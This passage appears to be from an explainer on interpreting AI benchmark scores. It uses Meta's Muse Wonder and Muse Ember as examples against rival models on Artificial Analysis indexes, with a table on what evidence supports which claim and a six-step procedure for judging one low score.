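Meta could object that the language models that grade AA-Briefcase come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and may give higher ratings to work in the style of their own model families. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to limit this bias, and its effect on the index would be small anyway. A rating of R enters the average as (R − 500) / 2000 with a weight of 15%, so a bias of 100 rating points would lower Muse Wonder's score by 0.75 points out of the 21.

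This doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better purchase for everyone. It takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on the index, while Muse Wonder costs $6.95. Muse Ember, Meta's cheap model, costs $0.14 and matches Muse Wonder on AutomationBench-AA.

### Evidence for four different claims

| Claim about a model | Evidence that supports it | The case of Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on this test | A gap larger than chance, with the same version of the test and comparable settings | Well supported against Gemini 4 Argon on AutomationBench-AA |
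| Worse at this kind of task | Lower scores on several tests of that kind, with different makers and formats, some of them held out | Fairly well supported against Fable 5.2 on the index's agent tests, but untested on personal errands |
| Less able in general | A clear deficit across many kinds of test, most of them held out | Well supported against Fable 5.2, by 21 points over nine tests |
| Unsuitable for this user | Failures on the user's own tasks, or a price, delay or refusal rate the user can't accept | Depends on the user, and Fable 5.2 may be the unsuitable one |

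A single low score can establish only the claim in the first row. For the last row, a price list may be enough without a benchmark.

### A procedure for one low score

Muse Ember scores 21.1% on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, the lowest score among the similarly capable models that Artificial Analysis compared.

1. **Find a fair comparison.** Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same overall index score as Muse Ember, 36, and the same token prices. Its accuracy is 34.7%, with both models at their highest reasoning setting.
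2. **Compare the gap with chance.** The gap is 13.6 points. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the gap is not luck.
3. **Ask whether rivals could have seen the answers.** Artificial Analysis removed the questions it had made public before the October revision, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for a gap this large.
4. **Separate wrong answers from missing ones.** Muse Ember declines 64% of the questions. It answers the other 36% and gets about 59% of those right. Haiku 5.5's hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer, is about 35%. It therefore attempts roughly 58% of the questions and gets about 60% of those right. To catch up, Muse Ember would have to attempt another 22% of the questions and get about 62% of them right, although these are questions it chose to skip. The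 low score probably reflects both caution and a real lack of knowledge.
5. **Look at the other results.** Muse Ember beats Haiku 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 40.9% to 32.8% and loses on FrontierCode 2.0 by 27.2% to 34.9%. Both tests are small, and the overall index is tied. The low score is no reason to think Muse Ember less able in general.
6. **Ask whether the user needs the missing ability.** Someone who wants facts from a model's memory should prefer Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gets 50.5% on the same test. A company that wants to move records between business apps can mostly ignore the 21.1%, because the task supplies the facts, and should try Muse Ember on 20 of its own jobs.
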